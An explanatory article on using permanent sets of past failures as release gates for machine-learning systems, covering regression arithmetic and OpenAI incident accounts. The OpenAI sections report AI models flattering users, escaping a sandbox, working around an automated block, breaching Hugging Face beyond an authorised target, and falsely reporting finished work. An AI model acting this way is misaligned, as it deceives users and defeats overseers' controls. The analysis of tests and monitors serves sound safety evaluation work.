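# Permanent sets of known hard cases as a release gate for machine-learning methods

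## What a permanent set of hard cases is and how it decides a release

A hard case is an input or situation that an earlier version of a machine-learning system handled wrongly or only just got right. Some developers collect these cases in a permanent set and run every new version on it. If they also set a rule in advance for when failures on the set block or delay a release, the set serves as a release gate. Developers use this practice for ordinary office software and for systems whose mistakes can injure people, such as self-driving cars. It helps them avoid releasing the same mistake twice, but it is much harder to judge from a pass on old failures whether a new version will fail in ways nobody has seen yet.

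The idea comes from software engineering. A regression is a fault that a change introduces into something that used to work, and regression testing means re-running old tests after each change to catch such faults. Old bugs come back surprisingly often. A fix can get lost when programmers merge two versions of the code, or someone might redesign a feature and repeat the original mistake. Sometimes the fix covered only the situation in which someone first noticed the bug. For each bug they fix, programmers therefore write and keep a small test that fails if the bug is present. Many projects run the whole collection automatically every night or after every change.

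AI developers have adopted this practice almost unchanged. In Anthropic's *continuous evals in ci*, guidance for teams that use its Claude models, the team that owned an incident in live use writes a test for it, and every such test stays in the suite. A reviewer looks at any configuration change that lowers the pass rate before it goes in. This gate is fairly soft, because the reviewer can still approve the change.

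Suppose a firm uses a language model to read suppliers' invoices and pay them. A German supplier bills it for "1.250 EUR", meaning one thousand two hundred and fifty euros, because Germans use a point to separate thousands. The model records the amount as 1.25, and the firm pays one euro and twenty-five cents.

The firm could instead test its reader on 500 invoices drawn at random from last year's post. This would estimate how often the reader fails in actual use, but if only one invoice in 400 has a German-style total, there is a better than one-in-four chance that the sample contains none. The firm could also run a public benchmark, which is a published collection of documents with answers. Benchmarks are good for comparing products, but they aren't designed around this firm's suppliers, and the answers may already be in the model's training data. Or the firm could pay a few people to spend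 a week trying to break the reader. They might find twenty new faults, but that would make the firm safer next year only if someone turned the faults into tests and kept running them. A hard-case set consists of failures that really happened, and it stays in use after the version that produced them is replaced.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (January 2026) distinguishes capability evaluations, which start with a low pass rate and give a team something to work towards, from regression evaluations, on which a system should score nearly 100 percent. Tasks can "graduate" from the first kind to the second, and a hard case usually does. No version passes the case when it enters the set, so a strict gate would stop every release, including releases that fix other things. Someone therefore has to decide the date from which each case counts.

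### The life of one case

The supplier's complaint reveals the problem with the German invoice. Anthropic recommends looking for such failures in bug trackers and support queues. It considers 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures enough to start with, because early changes to a system have large effects that can be detected with a small set.

Next, an engineer tries to reproduce the failure. She runs the same scan through the same version of the reader ten times, with the same settings, and it gets the amount wrong seven times. If it had been right every time, the fault might have been elsewhere, perhaps in a blurred upload or with a clerk who typed over the result.

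Then she removes the logo, the address and the line items one at a time, checking after each cut that the failure is still there, until she has a short German page with one number on it. This shows what triggers the failure, and the small case takes little compute to run. But if she cuts too far and leaves only "1.250", with no language or country, the case has no right answer. Anthropic's test for a good task is that two experts, working separately, would reach the same verdict on whether an output passes.

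The case now needs a grader, which decides whether an output is right. Here, a few lines of code can compare the recorded amount with a stored answer, 1,250.00. If the output is a letter to a customer, the grader may have to be a person or another model. Graders and stored answers can be wrong, so it helps to also store a known good output and check that the grader accepts it.

She should also add an opposite case, in which a fuel company bills the firm at "1.250 EUR" per litre and the number does mean one and a quarter. Without it, a reader that treated every point as a thousands separator would pass. Anthropic met the same problem when it built tests for web search in its Claude chatbot. A team that tests only whether the model searches when it should may end up with a model that searches for almost everything.

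The engineer files the case with its history: the date, the version that failed, the harm the mistake caused, the change that fixed it and every result since. After that, each release candidate runs on the case, starting from a clean environment so that it can't use anything left by earlier trials. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by looking through the version history from previous trials.

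A fix might only add a line to the reader's instructions explaining that this supplier writes thousands with a point. The case then passes, but a month later a Swiss supplier sends a bill for "1'250.00" and the reader fails again. This is overfitting to the set, where the system improves on the recorded cases but not on similar unrecorded ones. A partial remedy is to write several similar cases and keep them in a held-out set, hidden from everyone who builds or tunes the reader.

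Cases need upkeep too. If the grader rejects "1250" because it expects "1250.00", the firm repairs the grader and re-runs older versions so that the history stays comparable. If all the German suppliers switch to electronic invoices with a separate field for the amount, the firm can retire the case. It has less reason to retire a case just because every recent candidate passes it. Such a case no longer helps to tell good candidates from better ones, but it will still catch the old mistake if it returns.

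### Why the software practice does not carry over unchanged

*How to Test Machine Learning Code and Systems* (Yan, 2020) distinguishes software tests, which check written logic, from machine-learning tests, which check learned logic. When a model misreads German totals, there is no faulty line of code to correct, so the engineer has to retrain the model or change its instructions. Either can also alter how it handles unrelated inputs. *Pioneer Agent* (Atreja, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fastino Labs that repairs small language models after failures in use. On the company's own benchmark of synthetic logs, naive retraining lowered a model's score by up to 43 points. That is not a typical figure, because the logs contain deliberate noise and the company has its own product in the comparison. The result still shows that repairing known failures can break a great deal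 else.

A language model's outputs also normally vary from run to run. Ordinary software mostly gives the same output for the same input, and programmers treat a test that passes only sometimes as a problem to fix. Anthropic gives the example of an agent, a model that acts through software tools, which succeeds at a task in 75 percent of trials. The chance that it succeeds three times in a row is 0.75³, or about 42 percent. A single pass on the German invoice is weak evidence that the reader has learned anything about German invoices, because the broken version got it right three times in ten.

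The third difficulty is that averages hide losses. Suppose the old reader handles 180 of 200 cases and the new one 184. The new one may have gained four cases and lost none. It may also have gained fourteen and lost ten. Researchers call each of those ten losses a negative flip, a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) defines the negative flip rate over the cases that the old model got right:

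NFR = Pr[new model wrong | old model right]

In the example, that is 10 out of 180, or 5.6 percent, even though the overall score rose by two percentage points. These flips occur in both image and language tasks. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) reports that in classification they are most likely when a new version has to cover additional categories, which is a common reason for releasing one. Flips can also occur when the total is unchanged. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) analyses 5,000 recorded runs in which six language models tried to fix real software problems. In its comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the totals were identical, but the model solved a different set of problems.

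The most detailed recent demonstration is *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (Huo, Wan and colleagues, October 2026). It studied learned world models, which predict how a scene will develop and are used in video analysis, driving and robotics, and tested them on a benchmark of 506 video pairs. In each pair, one video shows something physically possible, such as a barrier stopping a solid object, and the other shows something impossible, such as the object passing through the barrier. The model's verdict is correct if it scores the possible video as more plausible. Huo and colleagues ran every pair under four fixed settings, which differ in how many frames the model uses, and counted the correct verdicts. A pair with four correct verdicts is a consistent pass, one with zero is a consistent fail, and one with two is inconclusive.

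They then compared versions of the test harness, the code that feeds videos to the model and turns its output into a score. The model was Meta's V-JEPA 2, with the same weights throughout. The first revision fixed a bug that had averaged empty padding values into the scores. Accuracy by majority verdict rose only from 48.3 to 48.5 percent, but 11 pairs changed label. Six improved and five got worse, including three that went from consistent pass to consistent fail.

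The second revision deliberately changed how much context the model received. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points to 51.1 percent, and 214 of the 506 pairs changed label, 114 for the worse and 100 for the better. The number of pairs with a correct majority verdict fell from 228 to 226. Accuracy rose only because more pairs split two-two and were excluded, which reduced the denominator from 470 to 442. A gate that required accuracy not to fall would have passed both revisions. Counting flips in the majority verdict would have worked better but still missed 43 regressions, most of them pairs that went from four correct verdicts to three.

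These numbers call for caution because they concern only two revisions of one harness, and Huo and colleagues chose how to count regressions after seeing the results. V-JEPA 2 also did no better than chance on the benchmark, so it is a poor stand-in for a product that passes nearly all its hard cases. Still, the study shows that the harness needs version control as much as the model does. If the firm changes the resolution at which it scans test invoices, it can no longer use its old results as a baseline.

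### Pass rules and their arithmetic

The obvious rule is that a candidate must pass every case. Take a set of 200 cases and a candidate that passes each one with probability 0.995, independently of the others. The chance that it passes them all is

0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A system that passes each of the 200 cases 99.5 percent of the time has a 37 percent chance of passing the gate. That is the highest chance possible with an average pass rate of 99.5 percent. If the system always passes 198 of the cases and passes the other two half the time, the average is the same, but the chance of passing all 200 drops to 25 percent. For a system that is equally reliable on every case to have a 95 percent chance of passing the gate, it would need to fail each case only about once in 3,900 runs.

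A team under deadline will be tempted to run the gate again after a failure. With five attempts, the candidate from the example has a 90 percent chance of passing every case in at least one of them. The rule therefore has to specify the number of attempts.

A threshold is less strict. Yan's demonstration, which predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, requires accuracy above 0.82 on test data. For the 200 invoices, the firm might allow two failures, and the candidate with 0.995 accuracy would then pass 92 percent of the time. But a threshold counts all failures equally, and the two it allows may be the most expensive in the set. The firm could keep a short list of cases that no candidate may fail and apply the threshold to the rest.

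Another option is to compare the new version with the old one case by case and allow no case to get worse. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues made this a training constraint. The model must improve while its negative flip rate, the share of cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong, stays at zero or below a set constant. Atreja and colleagues use a version of this in practice. Their retrained model must pass an evaluation on the recorded failures, and on a separate set it may get wrong at most two cases that it previously got right. They chose a count over a percentage because even one systematic regression deserves investigation, and a percentage would allow more regressions as the set grew.

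That reasoning is sound for a model whose outputs never vary. If outputs do vary, chance alone can use up some of the allowance. If the 0.995 system is compared with an exact copy of itself, one run each, the copy will show about one negative flip on 200 cases and will fail a strict no-case-worse rule 63 percent of the time. On 1,000 cases it will show about five flips, more than the two that Atreja and colleagues allow. As a firm adds cases, its gate would become more likely to block a system that has not changed.

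Repeated trials help, but how much depends on how the firm combines them. The table shows the chance that a good candidate and a clearly worse one would each pass a 200-case gate, assuming all runs are independent.

| Rule | 99.5% success per run | 98% success per run |
|---|---|---|
| Every case, one run each | 37% | 2% |
| At most two failed cases, one run each | 92% | 24% |
| Every case, three successes in three runs | 5% | almost 0% |
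| Every case, at least two successes in three runs | 99% | 79% |

The majority rule in the last row removes most of the noise, but it also lets the worse candidate through four times in five. This makes it unsuitable for an invoice reader, because the firm pays each invoice once, with no majority vote to correct an error. Anthropic similarly holds that success in every trial matters where customers expect reliable behaviour each time, while one success in several is enough where a user can pick the attempt that worked. The same weakness appeared in real data in the world-model study, where a majority verdict missed 43 regressions.

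### What a clean sheet can and cannot bound

Statisticians have a convenient formula for tests that turn up no failures at all. Let a system fail on a share p of the inputs it meets in use, and draw n of those inputs at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Set this equal to 0.05 to find the largest failure rate that a clean run leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

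For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. This is the rule of three. If n random trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. If the reader handles 200 randomly drawn invoices without a mistake, its failure rate is probably below 1.5 percent. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, the firm needs 3,000 randomly drawn invoices handled without a mistake.

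The same formula does not work for 200 hard cases, because its derivation requires inputs that come at random from actual use and a system that nobody has tuned to those inputs. A hard-case set fails both conditions by design. In the extreme case, a program that only stores the 200 correct answers would get a perfect score and could fail on every other invoice.

Splitting the failure rate into two parts makes the gap visible. Let s be the share of invoices that resemble something in the set, a the failure rate on those and b the failure rate on all the others:

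p = s · a + (1 − s) · b

If one invoice in 400 has German-style totals, s is 0.0025. Even if passing all 200 cases proved that a is zero, b could be anything. Passing does not prove that a is zero either, because one German invoice, or ten that happened to cause complaints, is not a random sample of German invoices. Running each of the 200 cases fifteen times produces 3,000 results, but these do not bound the overall error rate at one in a thousand. They only measure more precisely how the reader does on those 200 cases.

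The formula also fails in the other direction. A candidate that misses a tenth of the hard cases may misread only one invoice in ten thousand overall, because people chose those cases for their difficulty. The cases were also difficult for one particular model, which skews comparisons with others. To measure how often its reader fails, the firm has to test it on a fresh random sample of invoices, and draw a new sample once it has tuned the reader on the old one.

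### How common the practice is

The older evidence suggests that few machine-learning projects kept regression tests of any kind. In *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild*, Openja, Khomh and colleagues (2023) examined the test code of 11 popular open-source projects, including a self-driving platform and a speech recogniser. They found regression tests in three, where these made up an average of 1.43 percent of test cases. (The paper gives the share of projects as 33 percent, which would fit three out of nine, but three out of 11 is 27 percent.) One of the three, nupic, runs a set of standard experiments after every change, and these fail if prediction accuracy falls below fixed thresholds. This is a regression gate, but it uses averages rather than a record of past failures. The sample is small and provides little evidence about products built on today's language models.

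*A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) covers newer software and a much larger sample, but measures something slightly different. It examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. Of these, 87.3 percent had conventional software tests, 49.7 percent had some form of evaluation, benchmark or simulated attack, and only 5.1 percent had tests against hostile instructions hidden in the agent's input, or similar attacks.

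Dai and colleagues did not count regression tests separately, so the two surveys together do not show a trend. They describe the conventional tests as mostly regression tests, but those tests check for ordinary software faults, such as a setting that the program fails to save. Tests of the model's decisions were much less systematic. The labels record only that a test exists in the repository. Outsiders cannot see whether anyone holds back a release when the test fails, and neither survey covers the private test suites of the companies that train the largest models.

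## How incidents became tests at OpenAI

OpenAI keeps its test suites private, but it has published accounts of two incidents that led it to write new tests. In April 2025 it withdrew a ChatGPT update that flattered users, and in 2026 it paused an internal model that kept working around its restrictions. Most of the detail comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting its fixes as successful. The company is still fairly frank in both accounts about what the earlier tests did not cover.

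### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night and started restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

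A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company reviewed a new version of a model before launch. OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test prompts on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Its own experts also talked to the model, which they informally called a "vibe check". Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm by malicious users. A model that passed the safety checks then went to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares users' reactions to the new and old versions.

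The update's offline evaluations generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. The only warning came from some expert testers, who reported that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to look for.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged it, and research teams were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the release process. OpenAI could have written the missing test before anything went wrong. The incident is therefore more useful as an example of how long a risk known to researchers can go untested than as evidence about failures that nobody can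 foresee.

The A/B test is the more instructive failure because it used real people with real questions, which a fixed set of hard cases lacks, and still failed because of how it was graded. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a single-minded pursuit of human approval, in which a model exploits the quirks of the people judging it without giving better answers. If approval decides the result, a sycophantic model should do well. A larger test would have measured the same misleading quantity more precisely.

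The update also added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This is a good reason to run a hard-case set on the finished candidate, even if engineers have already tested each change separately.

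OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' unease, and later called this "the wrong call". Until then, it had used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches. Under the new rule, problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality would be grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence was a rough measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also said it would add sycophancy evaluations to the release process.

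That gives the testers more influence, at least formally. The arrangement is still looser than the pass rules of an ordinary regression suite, because OpenAI did not say what score, or how many worried testers, would block a release.

### What the sycophancy scores show

The first published measurements came that August in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model. OpenAI tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could prompt a sycophantic answer. Lower scores are better.

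| Model | Sycophancy score | Change from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, most recent version | 0.145 | – |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 | 64% lower |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | 72% lower |

OpenAI also checked a random sample of the fast version's answers in early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users. Both falls in real use were slightly larger than the 64 percent fall on the fixed set. This is the best evidence in OpenAI's account that progress on a known failure carried over to conversations outside the test set.

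The online figures are limited evidence because OpenAI calls them preliminary and reports only relative changes, without the starting rate. A 75 percent fall could mean going from four sycophantic answers in 100 to one in 100, or from four in 1,000 to one in 1,000.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. It does not state whether the same grader produced both the reward and the test results. If so, the model may partly have learned to give answers that this grader scores well, much as the earlier update had learned to give answers that users like. The check on real traffic would not reveal this if it used the same grader.

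A more basic gap is that the table includes the most recent GPT-4o but not the withdrawn April update. When the engineer in the invoice example wrote her test, she first made sure that the broken reader failed it. OpenAI may well have done the same, but without a score for the April update, nobody outside the company can tell whether the new test would have caught the incident that prompted it.

The report also gives no pass mark for the sycophancy results. A decline on a safety test did not automatically stop a launch in August 2025. The same report notes that the fast version had become worse at following the instruction hierarchy, which puts a developer's rules above a user's, but OpenAI released the model anyway and promised a fix.

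In the contents list of the GPT-6 Astra system card, published in September 2026, sycophancy no longer has its own heading, although the alignment chapter has sections on restrictions, deception and several other subjects. OpenAI might have stopped running the sycophancy test, folded it into another one or kept running it without publishing the result. The case would have left the permanent set only if OpenAI had stopped running the test.

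### A model that kept trying

The second incident involved behaviour that earlier models had hardly been capable of. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a general-purpose model that was built to work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI let some staff use the model under monitoring and saw unwanted behaviour that its existing evaluations had not caught.

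One example involved an OpenAI model working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told its model to post results only to an internal Slack channel, but the model followed the contest's instructions to post them on the public site GitHub. To do so, it spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it away from outside systems. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the submitted method, and six later record-setting entries credited it.

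In another case, the model found that other systems had submitted private solutions to the problem it was working on, and it tried to get them from the system that ran the evaluation. An automated check blocked the attempt. The model then worked around the check, openly acknowledging this in its comments and reasoning.

OpenAI gives two reasons why its controls did not cover such behaviour. First, many of the controls judged one action at a time, and a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to a result that nobody would approve. Second, newer models are more persistent, whereas earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they ran into a restriction.

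Whenever a new version can do something its predecessors could not, it can also fail in ways that a set of their hard cases doesn't include. The contest failure took about an hour of sustained effort, so a set collected from models that stopped early could not have contained it. Even if the old cases were all correct and well maintained, a perfect score on them would have been almost no evidence of how a model behaves in the second hour.

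OpenAI paused access to the model and made several changes before restoring it on a limited basis. It built evaluations from the observed failures. It had found that its models tended to forget instructions over long sessions, so it trained the model to remember them better. It added a monitor that follows the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. It also gave users a better view of what the model had done.

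### Testing the model and testing the monitor

OpenAI used the old failures to test both the model and the monitor. The new evaluations tested whether the model still misbehaved in situations likely to prompt it. OpenAI describes these as adversarial evaluations developed from observed failures, and argues that such tests should match real sessions in kind and length. The replays tested whether the monitor would stop the model if it misbehaved again.

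OpenAI says that doing better on evaluations derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in actual use. If that held generally, it would strongly support using hard-case sets as a release gate. But OpenAI gives no figures for either the test scores or behaviour in use, so readers cannot tell whether a large improvement on the tests led to a large or a small improvement in practice.

There was also no comparison group. OpenAI changed the training, the monitoring and the users' controls in the same period, and it restored only limited access. Any of these could have reduced the number of bad outcomes. To isolate the effect of the incident tests, the company could have given some staff a version improved using those tests and others a version without that work, with the same monitor for both. It reports no such comparison, and no outside group checked the result.

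OpenAI reports that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. How reassuring this is depends on how much people used the model, and OpenAI does not give the number of sessions. By the rule of three, 30 comparable sessions without a serious incident would still allow a rate as high as about 10 percent. The monitor was also running throughout, so the record covers the model and its safeguards together and can't show whether the model had stopped trying to get around them.

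For the replays, OpenAI took a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously misbehaved and ran it there again with the new safeguards switched on. They caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. (It also replays ordinary conversations to forecast how a model will behave after release, which is a separate exercise.)

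According to a footnote, the model may not repeat its original misbehaviour in a replay, because its outputs vary and OpenAI cannot rebuild the old environment perfectly. Suppose engineers replay 20 environments, the model misbehaves in eight, and the monitor catches six of those eight. Its catch rate is 75 percent. Counting all 20 replays as tests of the monitor would give 90 percent, although it had nothing to catch in 12 of them. Even the 75 percent figure would be uncertain, because with only eight events the true catch rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 35 and 97 percent.

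OpenAI does not publish the number of replays or the number in which the model misbehaved. Engineers could avoid part of the problem by also showing the monitor the recorded sessions from the original incidents, which are certain to contain the misbehaviour. The recordings would test whether the monitor detects the old failures, while fresh runs would test it on the model's current behaviour.

The severity ratings are debatable too. In one action the safeguards missed, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine. The command did no damage because it timed out. In another, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried, unsuccessfully, to get into some that belonged to the user's colleagues. A grader who looks at the damage done will call these minor, but one who looks at what the model attempted might not, and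 a slightly different replay could have ended worse.

A monitor can also get a perfect catch rate by interrupting everything, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to reduce unnecessary interruptions, but does not report rerunning the replays after those adjustments. The earlier result may therefore no longer describe the monitor in use.

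### A test built from the Hugging Face break-in

A third incident led to a test with published results. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the agents were trying to complete their assignment. OpenAI then drew on the incident to build an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to attack. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its production safeguards, went beyond the target 48 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the new model.

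This is a large difference, and the failure being tested is serious. But OpenAI did not give the number of attempts in its announcement. If there were 100 independent attempts, the true failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 3 percent.

The significance of the zero also depends on what the model had seen in training. Six days after the launch, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. A test written after training is better evidence of a general change in behaviour than one the developers were already working towards. The revision also clarified how the honeypot test relates to the training and to the Hugging Face incident. In that test, a model comes across a tempting decoy while working on a hard problem. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in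 other settings.

An outside result supports that caution. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that, in a simulation, the British government's AI Security Institute found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. This test and the one inspired by the incident both concern a model that attacks something it has no permission to attack, but they rank the two models in opposite order. The set-ups differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, a developer who looked only at the test inspired by the incident would have concluded that this kind of behaviour was gone.

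OpenAI also introduced alignment evaluations that can block a model before OpenAI staff get broad access to it as a coding agent. A period of restricted use follows the evaluations. Testing before the public launch makes sense because the damage that summer came from unreleased models. In describing this step, OpenAI does not name the tests or the scores that would fail a model.

Some of these tests seem to be lasting. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 26 October for the model GPT-6.1 Terra, includes the honeypot test again in its contents list. OpenAI also changed some of its alignment evaluations in September and published results for GPT-6 Astra on the new versions to give later models a baseline.

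OpenAI's handling of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to drop its refusals, comes closest to a conventional hard-case set. *Safety overview* (2026) mentions regression tests against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. OpenAI also built a related fixed set by having attacker models write prompts that would defeat past GPT models. OpenAI warns that older models do worse on this set by design. Half the prompts come from an attacker model that supplied no training data, which gives a modest check on whether the new model learned to resist more than the attacks in its training data, although models wrote all the prompts.

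### The release that stopped

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). Mint reports that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside tools when that was unsafe. But it had become less likely to leave a difficult task unfinished. Digital Trends reports that Jain told the Wall Street Journal it remains hard to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. The long-running model had the same problem earlier in the year.

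OpenAI's cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case at the company of internal tests stopping a finished model. Free Press Journal reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but did not identify them. No available source shows that the tests came from past failures.

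The Hugging Face test measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised scope. Tests of honest reporting are older. In 2025 OpenAI found that its o3 model sometimes claimed to have done things it had not done. It built training tasks around the situations where this was worst, such as broken tools and coding jobs that could not be finished, and measured how often the next model deceived users in similar situations. The rate fell from 61 to 11 percent with broken browsing tools and from 47 to 17 percent in coding. A year later the GPT-6 Astra system card still had sections on coding deception and a broken search tool. GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed tests derived from these, but this is a guess based on circumstantial evidence, namely similar subjects and section titles.

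It's also unclear whether the decision followed a rule fixed in advance. No press report gives a score or threshold. A few days earlier, OpenAI had paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models because an agent had got onto the internet during training. Mint notes that this was a different model, but the company was under a good deal of scrutiny, and a borderline result may have mattered more in late September than in June.

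OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company had resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access. According to the safety findings that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model and its sibling, GPT-6.2 Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

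Honest reporting was one of the two grounds for shelving GPT-6.1, yet seven weeks later OpenAI released a model that had become worse at it in at least one respect. The decline may have been smaller this time, or OpenAI may have accepted it in return for gains elsewhere. Either way, OpenAI does not block every release in which a safety result gets worse. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, since he expects evaluations to become more misleading as models improve. He does not measure how far off the scores are, and the findings he quotes don't settle the question.

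## Whether hard prompts forecast behaviour after release

Besides its tests built from particular incidents, OpenAI has a broader set of hard cases drawn from everyday ChatGPT conversations, and it has published scores on this set since the summer of 2025. In 2026, some OpenAI researchers compared those scores with how the models behaved after release. They also tried forecasting that behaviour by replaying a random sample of ordinary conversations.

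### From the standard set to the hard prompts

OpenAI tests whether its models will produce content that its policies forbid, such as hateful abuse or help with a crime. In August 2025 it reported that its recent models handled the standard test set almost perfectly and that it would soon stop publishing the results. The set was saturated, meaning that nearly every new model passed and the results no longer distinguished good models from bad ones.

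The replacement was a set called Production Benchmarks ("production" is the industry's word for live use). It contains conversations in several languages, usually with many turns, and a language model grades each reply as unsafe or not. OpenAI at first described the conversations as representative of production data, although it had deliberately made the set harder than the old one. By December, OpenAI explained more precisely in its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) that it had built the set around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and that error rates on it did not represent average traffic. OpenAI repeated the warning for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

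OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) reported two tests with similar titles. "Production Benchmarks with Challenging Prompts" was the existing set of hard conversations, renamed to distinguish it from the other test. "Production Benchmarks with Representative Prompts" was a trial of the replay method, which uses ordinary conversations.

Error rates on hard prompts can be far higher than in ordinary use. On the hard prompts about harassment, 21 percent of GPT-5.4's answers were unsafe, roughly 330 times the rate in ordinary use, which was about 63 in 100,000.

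OpenAI uses the hard prompts in its launch decisions, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), but here too it publishes no pass mark. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the share of safe answers on gore fell from 80 percent for GPT-5.5 to 71 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 59 percent for the smallest model in the new family. OpenAI still released all the new models and pointed to its extra protections for users under 18.

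Sometimes a low score comes from a fault in the test set. GPT-5.5 at first scored 0.868 on hate, down from 0.943 for GPT-5.4. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. Three months later, after OpenAI had merged hate with harassment, GPT-5.5 scored 1.000 in the combined category, while GPT-5.4 still had 0.943. If OpenAI fixed the test without re-running the older models, part of the improvement comes from a change in grading.

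### Replaying ordinary conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the alternative. It has five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. The candidate model writes the next reply.
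3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions labels the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share that it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

In the trial before GPT-5.4's release, for example, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534 percent of the model's replies would comply with its harassment policy, which means about 47 violations in 100,000 replies. Actual use could prove that estimate wrong, but it could not disprove a score of 79 percent on hard prompts, because the score is not a prediction of how often replies will comply after release.

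The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments between August 2025 and March 2026. The models were the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. The researchers tracked 20 categories, of which eleven concern harmful content and nine concern conduct such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished work the model had not done.

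The conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, temporary chats and anything with an attached file. The forecasts therefore cover a large part of ChatGPT's traffic, but probably not the conversations that contain companies' confidential documents.

### Which method predicted the changes

The hard prompts cover nine of the content categories. Across three changes of model, there were therefore 27 cases in which both replay and the hard prompts could predict whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of these cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the hard prompts in seven.

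The gap consists of five instances, three on extremism and two on violent wrongdoing. The hard prompts gave no forecast for extremism because all four models tied at zero unsafe answers. Williams and colleagues count these ties as misses. Without the ties, replay gets nine out of ten right and the hard prompts get seven.

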